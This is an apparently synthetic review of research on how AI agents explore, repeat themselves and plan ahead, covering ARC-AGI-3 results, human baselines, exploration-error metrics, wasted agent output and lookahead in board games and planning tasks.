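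OpenAI had found a similar effect with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction. The model also produced about a sixth as much text. The official harness had made the model look worse at learning than it was, because it discarded the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

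François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for this benchmark. He considers a harness unfair if it contains knowledge of the games' format. The Decoder quoted this rule in a follow-up to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, its article on the earlier record. The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for a comparison with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago.

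How a model receives the game may matter too. People look at a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's runs received each frame as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested whether this difference explains the low scores of early 2026, using five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model.

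The foundation had argued instead that reading the frames was not what held models back. It cited Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code, which can read a grid for it. The five text games were also not exact copies of the originals, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature. Even so, the DiG-bench result suggests that a model could score near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March and still be quite able to learn the rules of a new game.

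### What the replays showed

The foundation publishes replays of the public games, which show how a model played as well as how it scored. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 of these replays, which its staff reviewed with the help of coding agents. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not turn this into a usable rule. In a game about painting with a bucket, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket to the right side and then dip it.

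GPT-5.5 failed differently. In a game built on mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

Some of the agents' successes were accidental. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, but the same assumption misled it on the second level, and it never recovered. A low action count on one level is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the game. Low counts across the later levels, which require knowing the actual rules, are much stronger evidence.

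Astra's replays, by contrast, show it keeping compact notes in its own notation, with the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it meant to take next. One note is a plan in the strict sense. It reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of two colours. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing.

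These notes probably come from the standard harness, where a model keeps only what it writes down. In the Provider Adapter, the preserved reasoning is hidden even from the testers, so the planning in the most successful runs is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

### Solvers written during play

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, from Fox and colleagues at Duke. It records every move and the resulting board in a file and lets the agent search that file and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program that found routes. It added a second program when it met guards it had to fight and a third for guards that patrolled. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the board.

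Fox and colleagues describe how such a solver works in a game called m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. The agent, running GPT-5.5, wrote functions that predict where both blocks end up after each move. It then ran a breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every new position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The solver found routes of more than 50 actions.

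With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves, far too many to try. But many sequences lead to the same position, and the search examines each position only once. In a maze with 100 open cells, two blocks have at most 10,000 joint positions, which a computer can check almost instantly. The agent scored 100% on this game in all five runs, while a coding agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

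The log and the code both helped. Across the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as a plain coding agent and 41.2% with the log. When it had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from June, scored 94.6% in the same harness with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

However, an agent does not need to write a simulator to use fewer actions than the human baseline. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gave all its agents access to Python but required only some to maintain a working program of the game's rules. The strictest version also had to replay its recorded moves through the program and reproduce every observation exactly. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an agent that described the rules in ordinary text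 completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The strictest version used fewer than half the baseline's actions and also succeeded at a lower effort setting.

This last result puts human-level efficiency a little before Astra, but only on public games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games did, and Rodionov warns that its performance on unseen games remains untested. The public games may also be easier than the semi-private ones. The foundation's paper says they are, while ARC Prize's testing policy says they are harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper.

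### Do models either grasp a game or fail?

Before the launch, the organisers expected even a model able to finish the games to need many more exploratory moves than people. After Astra, ARC Prize instead reported a "more binary-like pattern". Once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Only brute-force methods still finish levels slowly.

The rules of the test produce some of this pattern, because an agent that would have finished with six times the human action count counts as a failure. But this doesn't explain Astra's results. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If it had been learning slowly and barely finishing within the limit, many of its levels would have taken between one and five times the human count, and few did.

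The claim has less support for weaker models. Claude Opus 5's overall score of 30.2% could come from a mix of quick wins and failures, or from many slow wins. Opus 4.7's 37-action win also shows that a model can play a level efficiently without understanding the game.

### How the foundation set the human baseline

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people per game. According to its paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants saw each game only once. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all of it.

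The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The figures in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts on the public games, so most attempts fell short. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on these games. The baseline therefore reflects a typical successful player, who does considerably better than a typical participant.

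In the benchmark's early months, momom2 argued on LessWrong that its metric guarantees high scores for people, heavily penalises any performance below theirs and hides any above. The criticism was fair when the foundation was contrasting humans at 100% with machines below 1%. But it makes Astra's result more impressive, because Astra beat a standard that most of the human testers did not meet.

The baseline on the hardest levels comes from very few people. Only two of twelve participants finished the public game sp80. When two people complete a level, the rules use the slower result as the median, so one person's play sets the baseline for a level worth 29% of that game's score. Individual comparisons can therefore be unreliable. But the 55 semi-private games have at least 330 levels in total, so luck is unlikely to explain an average difference of 51.7%.

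In April 2026, the foundation made the baseline easier to beat by changing it from the second-best player on each level to the median player, so that a single lucky choice would matter less. It put the effect on scores at about half a percentage point, but nearly all models were failing nearly all levels at that time. The change could matter much more for a model that plays at human pace. The published results do not show whether Astra would also beat the second-best person on most levels.

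People also had little reason to save moves. They earned money for solving games within a time limit, so it made sense to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking for a minute first. The models did not know that the score depended on the number of actions either, according to OpenAI, but they think at length before moving even when nobody asks them to. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how each side divides its effort between thinking and acting, rather than a difference in understanding.

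### Where the search takes place

An agent can lower its action count by searching in its reasoning or in code, as clearly happened in PRO-LONG. In m0r0, the agent first had to infer the rules from its moves in the game, but its exhaustive breadth-first search then used no moves. A low action count therefore shows that the agent learned the rules from little experience, but not how it found its route once it knew them.

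Astra's official scores cannot come from code of this kind, because ARC Prize does not give models code tools by default and declares any exception. The model could still have searched in its reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, which is evidence against a large hidden search. But that run cost $23,457, about a third more than the run at maximum effort, so the model must have processed more text. It may have worked through its options in its visible replies.

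People remain far more cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The games also suit planning unusually well. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to establish a rule. If results varied by chance, even an excellent planner would have to repeat actions to learn what they do. Each game also has a fixed goal and a small set of actions, and nothing happens while the player thinks. The foundation cautions that its games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

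The game format was also public by September 2026. The foundation released its first games in July 2025 and warns in its paper that developers could train models on large numbers of imitations. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and the individual semi-private games were new to Astra. But a model may have seen the general style of game before, with its coloured grids and unexplained keys, while the people tested at the centre had not.

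## Is the trial systematic, or do agents repeat themselves?

A thorough brute-force search tries every option once. The maze solver that GPT-5.5 wrote for the game m0r0 came close to this, but it was a program that searched without making moves in the game. Agents rarely search this thoroughly through their own actions. In controlled tests up to early 2026, weaker models revisited what they had already explored, and even GPT-5 often settled for an early find while better options remained untried. In more realistic work in late 2026, agents still repeated themselves, but most of their wasted effort came from exploration that produced nothing useful.

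### Finding wasted moves without reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's moves alone usually don't show what it was trying to do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, therefore look for moves that make no sense under any reasonable strategy.

The agent walks over a grid one cell at a time. In each cell it learns which directions are open and whether the cell holds a task node. Some nodes have prerequisites, so the agent has to activate other nodes first and then come back. It succeeds when it activates the goal node. The nodes have random names, such as B4KD, so the model can't guess the order from general knowledge.

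The agent may make three moves for every open cell on the map, which is more than a systematic search needs. A walker that backs out of each dead end and never re-enters a finished branch can visit all n open cells in at most 2(n − 1) moves, so it would find every node within the limit.

At each step, the method works out which cells are worth heading for:

- If no known node is ready to activate, the targets are the unvisited cells next to visited ones, and the agent has to explore.
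- If the goal node is ready, its cell is the only target, and the agent has to exploit what it knows.
- If other nodes are ready and the agent has visited the whole map, the targets are those nodes, and it again has to exploit.
- If other nodes are ready and unvisited cells remain, both are targets, and the agent may do either.

A move is an error if it neither enters a target cell nor brings the agent closer to at least one target. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two targets, since every step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore also computes a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or activated a node:

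S = c + e + n.

Here c = |E| − |V| + 1 counts the closed loops in the agent's path, where |V| is the number of different cells it has visited and |E| is the number of different connections it has used between them. The term e counts each crossing of a connection after the second, and n counts each visit to a cell after the second. When there are several targets, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

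Suppose an agent in a known corridor starts in the middle, then goes up, back, down and back again. The last move is its third visit to the middle cell, so n rises from 0 to 1 and the method records an error. If the agent goes up again, it crosses the upper connection for the third time, and e rises too. Going along a connection and back once is not counted as an error, because even a sensible explorer has to back out of dead ends.

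Each error counts as an exploration error, an exploitation error, or both if the agent could have done either. The method then divides the number of errors of each type by the number of steps that called for that type of action.

### Why exploration errors track success

Across 13 models, a linear fit on the logarithm of exploration error explains nearly all the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error explains almost none (R² = 0.006). An agent has to find the nodes before it can activate them, so one that finds few has few chances to exploit them badly and can fail with a low exploitation error.

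The test's design accounts for part of the first correlation. When an agent fails, it is usually because it stops finding new cells and nodes, and the method counts much of that wandering as exploration error. The result is therefore better evidence that weaker models fail by revisiting places they have already explored than that exploration skill would predict success on other tasks. The error values also depend on the path each agent takes. Park and colleagues report an exploration error for GPT-4.1 of 0.123 in one comparison and 0.297 in another, with a success rate of 63% in both.

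Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map. In the second half of a run, Opus tended to head straight for known nodes, while Gemini kept passing through unvisited cells on its way, even when a path through visited cells was just as short.

Much of the weaker models' repetition seems to have come from losing track of the map. In one experiment, the harness listed the visited cells, the reachable cells not yet visited, and the nodes ready to activate, all of which the agent could have worked out from its own record. With the list, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. GPT-4.1 also succeeded on 80% of runs when given a one-sentence instruction to favour unvisited cells, compared with 50% when the instruction was to favour nodes it had already found.

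The random names make the test harder than most real work, where names carry information. When the researchers used cooking steps such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta" as names on another set of maps, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) likewise found that language models help with exploration when there are many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they can suggest good candidates.

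### Settling too early

An agent can also search badly without repeating itself, by trying only options close to an early success. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, published in January, tested for this with three tasks that contain attractive but poor solutions:

- In HillSearch, the agent picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
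- In TreeSearch, the agent uncovers rewards in a tree of 772 nodes and can only query nodes next to those it has already uncovered. Some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and end much higher.
- In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be right at the same time.

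The score is the best result the agent finds within a fixed number of queries, as a share of the best possible result. The researchers compared the models with simple programs a few lines long. HillSearch uses 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range, and the rest on points near the best one so far. TreeSearch picks its next node at random, but is more likely to pick one whose parent had a high reward. MaxSatSearch uses half its queries on random settings, then changes one switch at a time from the best setting.

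With 48 queries, the programs beat every model on all three tasks. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
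| GPT-5, four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

MaxSatSearch shows why random guessing can do so well. A random setting has a one in 16 chance of getting the four important switches right, so 24 random settings include a correct one about 79% of the time. In one failed run, Qwen2.5-7B changed only a few switches at a time, which reveals nothing about the four important switches until all of them are right. In a failed HillSearch run, the same model spread out its first six queries and then made the other 42 around low hills.

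Splitting the budget into separate runs and keeping the best result often helped. This is surprising because one long run could make the same queries, so an ideal searcher would gain nothing from the split. JafariRaviz and colleagues explain the gain with a model of diminishing returns, in which a run with a share x of the budget succeeds with probability q(x) = c·x^α, where α is below 1. If c = 0.2 and α = 0.5, one full run succeeds 20% of the time and a half-length run 14%. At least one of two half-length runs then succeeds 1 − (1 − 0.141)² = 26% of the time. Starting again frees the agent from its early choices. Splitting the budget didn't help in every case, and GPT-5's score on MaxSatSearch fell slightly.

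Summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which the researchers tested them. Every few queries, the harness replaced the record with an organised list of results. With six summaries, the model's HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries contained no new results, but they identified the parts of the range the agent had not tried, a strong hint about where to look next.

The tasks are designed to penalize early commitment, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at a higher setting. However, medium reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's scores on all three tasks.

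Researchers had seen early commitment before. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of its earlier results. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) found a similar pattern when agents delegated work to one of two other agents over 50 rounds. In most runs, the delegating agent settled on one of the two within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard bandit algorithm tried both and then mostly chose the better one.

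### Loops in puzzles

Puzzles provide the clearest cases of literal repetition. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Models failed on the larger versions, possibly because they had to keep track of the disks themselves.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed this burden for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model made one move per tool call. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves. Success still collapsed as the number of disks grew, and at fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once.

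The failing runs got stuck in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of the time the models repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried from the same position. The eight-disk puzzle has only 3⁸ = 6,561 legal positions, so a player who kept a list of visited positions and backtracked would be certain to finish. The models' choices also moved further from random play as the puzzle grew. They had firm preferences, but these were often wrong and did not change after failure.

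In late 2025, four language models without code tools behaved similarly on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They solved no puzzles when an external checker gave them the legal moves at each turn. They entered loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the solution.

Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, and both models they tested are much weaker than those of late 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, so it could not have looped this way much on those levels.

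### Four kinds of waste in longer tasks

For newer models, the best evidence comes from Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, published in November. They recorded six models on customer service, software repair and general tool use: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K3. Another language model then read each full trajectory and marked whatever the agent could have left out without losing useful work. It sorted the marked text into four kinds:

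- Restating means repeating information that the agent already has in front of it, such as a policy document or its own plan.
- Duplicate fetching means repeating a tool call whose result has not changed, such as reading the same file twice.
- Padding is text that does not advance the task, such as announcing an action just before taking it.
- A detour is exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

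The researchers call restating, duplicate fetching and padding "strict waste", because an agent already knows enough to avoid them. Detours are often unavoidable, because the agent has to follow a lead to find out that the lead is useless.

About 18% of the agents' output was waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more text than another agent needed to solve the whole task. Detours made up most of the waste for nearly all the models, which suggests that these agents wasted more text on unsuccessful exploration than on repetition. However, the percentages are based on the text the agents write, so they give little weight to repeated actions. A command to reread a file is only a few words long, and the file's contents don't count as output.

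Waste depended more on the task than on the model. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents must first find out which of many unfamiliar tools they need. For all six models, waste generally made up a larger share of the visible replies and tool calls in failed runs than in successful ones. The share was not consistently larger in longer runs, so a run's length alone doesn't show that an agent is repeating itself.

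### What happened when researchers deleted the waste

A judge can call text useless when the agent relies on it, so Zeng and colleagues deleted the text it had marked and checked whether the agent still worked. They used Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 because it was the only one of the six models that showed its full reasoning.

The first experiment removed strict waste from partly finished runs and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, deletion did not change the success rate at any of the three points tested. On MCP-Atlas, deletion after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%, but later deletions did no harm. Some early restatement may therefore help an agent get started.

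In a second experiment, they compared the agent's next action with and without the marked reasoning, sampling 16 continuations of each. The choice of action changed significantly at 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. When they deleted all earlier reasoning, it changed at 25.0% and 37.9% of turns. Their test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so the effect on SWE-bench Verified was very small.

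Finally, they deleted restatement and padding while the agent was working, before it chose each action.

| Reasoning deleted during the run | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatement and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Kimi-K3 could therefore do without nearly half its reasoning with little loss in performance, although the small drop on MCP-Atlas may be real. This is strong evidence that the model repeats itself in its reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether it repeats trials, because private reasoning uses up no actions and the researchers did not delete detours in any of these experiments. At higher reasoning effort, Kimi-K3's reasoning generally contained fewer detours and more restatement.

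### Repetition that the harness causes

Some repetition comes from faulty software around the model. When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 in several harnesses, three of the harnesses started software tasks in the wrong Python environment. The agent's programs could not load the packages they needed, so the agent kept retrying. One of the three, Kimi Code CLI, also offered a time limit that it then rejected, so the agent had to repeat the call.

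A few runs can also account for most of the repetition. In the OpenHands harness, about 10% of the MCP-Atlas trajectories contained 73% of all turns. The average number of steps would not show that most runs were short and a few went on far too long.

When the researchers cut off internet access, agents often kept trying to install software they could no longer reach. They produced much more text, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated many individual retries as reasonable. The method can therefore miss an agent that keeps working on a task it can no longer complete.

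### Telling an informative failure from a wasted one

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) offers a more useful way to judge a failed attempt. It labels an action "critical" if the action is part of the direct route to the solution, "exploratory" if it is off that route but rules out a plausible possibility or otherwise reduces uncertainty, and "noisy" if it is neither.

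Their instructions for labelling contain a practical rule. A failure is informative if it gives a competent agent a reason to change what it believes or does next. It is wasted if the agent would know just as much without it. The rule has several consequences:

- A first failed attempt to install a package can be informative, because it may reveal that the package is unavailable. Trying again in the same way is a waste unless something relevant has changed.
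- Running the same test again after editing the code is informative, even though the command is identical. So is repeating a test for a fault that appears only some of the time.
- An empty or vague result does not rule anything out merely because the attempt failed.

In one of their examples, an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had tried many times to start a server. The log recorded a successful start, but the server did not appear in the agent's list of open network ports. The agent took this as proof that the server was not running and proposed another check based on the same assumption. The list covered only addresses in the older IPv4 format, while the server used IPv6. Checking the IPv6 list revealed it at once. The conflict between the log and the list in the earlier failures was a useful clue, but the agent had not used it.

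In successful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, the share of noisy, or wasted, actions was 60.0% in web search, 28.0% in software engineering and 25.1% in command-line tasks. Command-line tasks had the largest share of exploratory actions, at 43.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled the actions with each run's outcome available, so an action could count as noisy even if it had seemed sensible at the time. These figures are not comparable with the 18% from Zeng and colleagues, who counted text instead of actions and included failed runs.

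Wasted actions are harder to recognise in advance. Sun and colleagues asked models to label 3,000 proposed actions. Always answering "noisy" would have been right for 45.5% of them, while GPT-5.5 was right for 56.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 60.8%. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 72.5%, but it was much better at identifying noisy actions than exploratory ones.

Although the trained model identified noisy actions imperfectly, letting it replace the ones it classified as noisy raised the Qwen agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, from 40.9% to 48.1%. Replacing actions at random at the same rate raised it only to 44.1%. With the trained model's replacements, the agent also searched more widely. Its longest series of searches without opening a page fell from 16.9 to 13.2 on average, and the number of different pages it requested rose from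 7.7 to 10.1. But when the Qwen agent had to propose its own replacement from the same record, accuracy fell to 36.2%, below the 40.9% it reached with no replacements.

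## Do agents look ahead before they act?

When given the complete rules, the strongest models of early 2026 could work out valid plans of more than 200 steps before acting. Older and weaker models don't look as far ahead, and some write out several future moves and then choose as if they had considered only the first. An agent looks ahead when it predicts where an action leads and that prediction affects its choice. It is hard to test whether the prediction affected the choice.

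### Search trees in a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a 4-by-9 board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and the first to line up four wins. Chess and Go are so common in training data that a model may play them from memory. Four-in-a-row is rarer, so a model is more likely to have to work out its moves.

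In the tournament, 27 models each played four games against every other model. The researchers left closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 out of the rest of the analysis because they return only summaries of their reasoning. This left 9,696 full reasoning traces from 14 models, in families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The findings therefore don't cover the leading closed models of 2025 or late 2026.

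GPT-5 extracted a search tree from each trace by listing every move that the player had explicitly considered. The player's own candidate moves are at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. For example, a model might write that it could play cell A, that the opponent would then answer at B or C, and that it could also play D. Its tree would have two branches, A with two replies below it and D with none. In a sample that the researchers checked, the extracted trees closely matched trees that people had made from the same traces.

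Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more at the higher of its two reasoning-effort settings, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. But the advantage of larger trees came from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Depth did not predict winning after controlling for breadth.

The models' average depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated their depth at 4 to 6 moves, with stronger players searching deeper. The comparison is loose because that study inferred people's depth from the moves they chose, while Chen and colleagues measured the models' depth from the text the models wrote.

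### Whether deeper moves affect the choice

The researchers next tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They used a formula h(s) that scores a position s by the patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. The player's patterns raise the score and the opponent's lower it. They then compared two ways of using this formula:

- The full-tree model applies h only where each line of moves ends, then works backwards. A position's value V(s) is the highest value among the next positions if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.
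- The myopic model sets V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, and the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions that score 1 and 4. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, and the replies lead to positions that score 2 and 3. The myopic model predicts A, because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree model scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2, and the model predicts B.

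The myopic model predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree model did. On turns where the two predictions differed, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. A blended version gave the deeper positions an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to 0 for every language model. In the earlier study, by contrast, tree search predicted people's moves better.

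The fit may exaggerate how short-sighted the models are. A tree contains only the moves a model named, so if the model left out the opponent's best reply, the full-tree calculation overrates that branch. The myopic score also includes some foresight, because it counts the opponent's threats when the opponent is about to move. A player who gives those threats a lot of weight is in effect guarding against the next reply. The language models that gave them more weight won more games.

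In a pruning experiment that did not use the formula, researchers deleted selected paragraphs from three models' finished traces, returned the shortened text to the model and let it choose again.

| Text missing from the trace | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
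| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The analysis of the chosen move mattered, but nearly all of its effect came from the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences. Those paragraphs may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, for example that the move wins by force. Deleting the deeper paragraphs would then remove the reasoning but leave its conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that these models didn't need the deeper text once they had the shallow assessment, but not that the deeper text never influenced that assessment. Even with all analysis of the chosen move deleted, the models made the same move on 40% to 68% of turns, so something else, such as their opening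 survey of the board, also influenced the choice.

Ignoring deep lookahead may also be sensible. Chen and colleagues point out that acting on unreliable predictions of later positions could make a model's play worse.

### Planning in advance and planning while acting

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that acting step by step need never be harder than planning in advance. They also tested whether models do equally well both ways, using 50 tasks that involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. The model reads each task in ordinary English, while a hidden formal version determines whether each action is allowed. Forty of the tasks have a solution, and the shortest solutions take between 2 and 63 actions.

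The four models were already old when the results came out in October 2026: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite followed within months. None had been trained for long reasoning. The researchers wanted them because they were testing prompting methods that other teams had designed for models of this kind.

A plan written in advance fails if any action is disallowed or if the last one doesn't reach the goal. An agent acting step by step gets 20 calls, or three times the length of the shortest solution if that is more, and a single disallowed action ends the attempt.

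This limit is high enough for an agent to plan before it acts. Fetching the full task description takes four calls and submitting takes one, so a ten-action plan takes 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 calls. If no shorter solution exists, the agent is allowed 30. Every successful plan in the experiment would have fitted within its limit.

In practice, all four models did worse when acting. The table shows the share of solvable tasks each one solved.

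| Model | In advance, plain prompt | In advance, best of six prompts | Acting, best of three agent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

When GPT-4o planned in advance, it did best if the prompt asked it to think step by step before writing the plan. More elaborate methods helped less. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as the plain prompt and lowered the success rate for three of the four models.

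The agents rarely inspected the state before changing it. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh inspection, and in 58% of the runs that contained any action, the agent never inspected the state. They had been told that a disallowed action would end the attempt and advised to check when unsure. Disallowed actions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks.

Failing to look can't explain the whole gap, because a model that writes its plan in advance doesn't look either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely committed to their first actions before they had a complete plan, which would be the greedy, step-by-step policy that Wang and colleagues described. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action didn't help. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state, so disallowed actions stayed almost as common. With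 the reviewer, 15.0% of runs on solvable tasks used up their calls, compared with 0.6% without it.

### A more forgiving simulator

Acting step by step did no harm in a setting where mistakes could be undone. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, on 102 problems in Blocksworld, a standard test of planning programs in which the planner rearranges stacks of labelled blocks one block at a time. The simulator could list the allowed actions, reported the new state after every move and let the agent start again. Every method had 180 seconds per problem.

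A classical planner, Fast Downward, solved 87 problems (85.3%). The stepwise agent solved 68 (66.7%), and the same model writing whole plans solved 65 (63.7%). The three-problem difference between the agent and the whole-plan approach could easily be chance, since the researchers ran each problem only once. The agent also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem as the whole-plan approach.

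The whole-plan method was itself a form of trial and error. When a checker rejected a plan, the harness prompted the model for a new one without giving the reason. The model made a median of two attempts on the problems it solved and 15 on those it didn't. The 63.7% therefore measures how often the model produced a valid plan within three minutes of trying, which is a lower standard than producing one on the first attempt.

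Several differences between the two studies probably explain why acting hurt so much in only one of them. The simulator showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the state after every move, while the older models had to ask for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could also start over, while a single disallowed action ended the attempt for the older models.

When the agent and the whole-plan method both solved a problem, their plans were about the same length. Most were shorter than those of a second version of Fast Downward, which keeps looking for better plans until its time runs out. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling solutions to a very familiar puzzle, because step-by-step feedback should have led to better plans if the model had been reasoning.

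### Recognising impossible tasks

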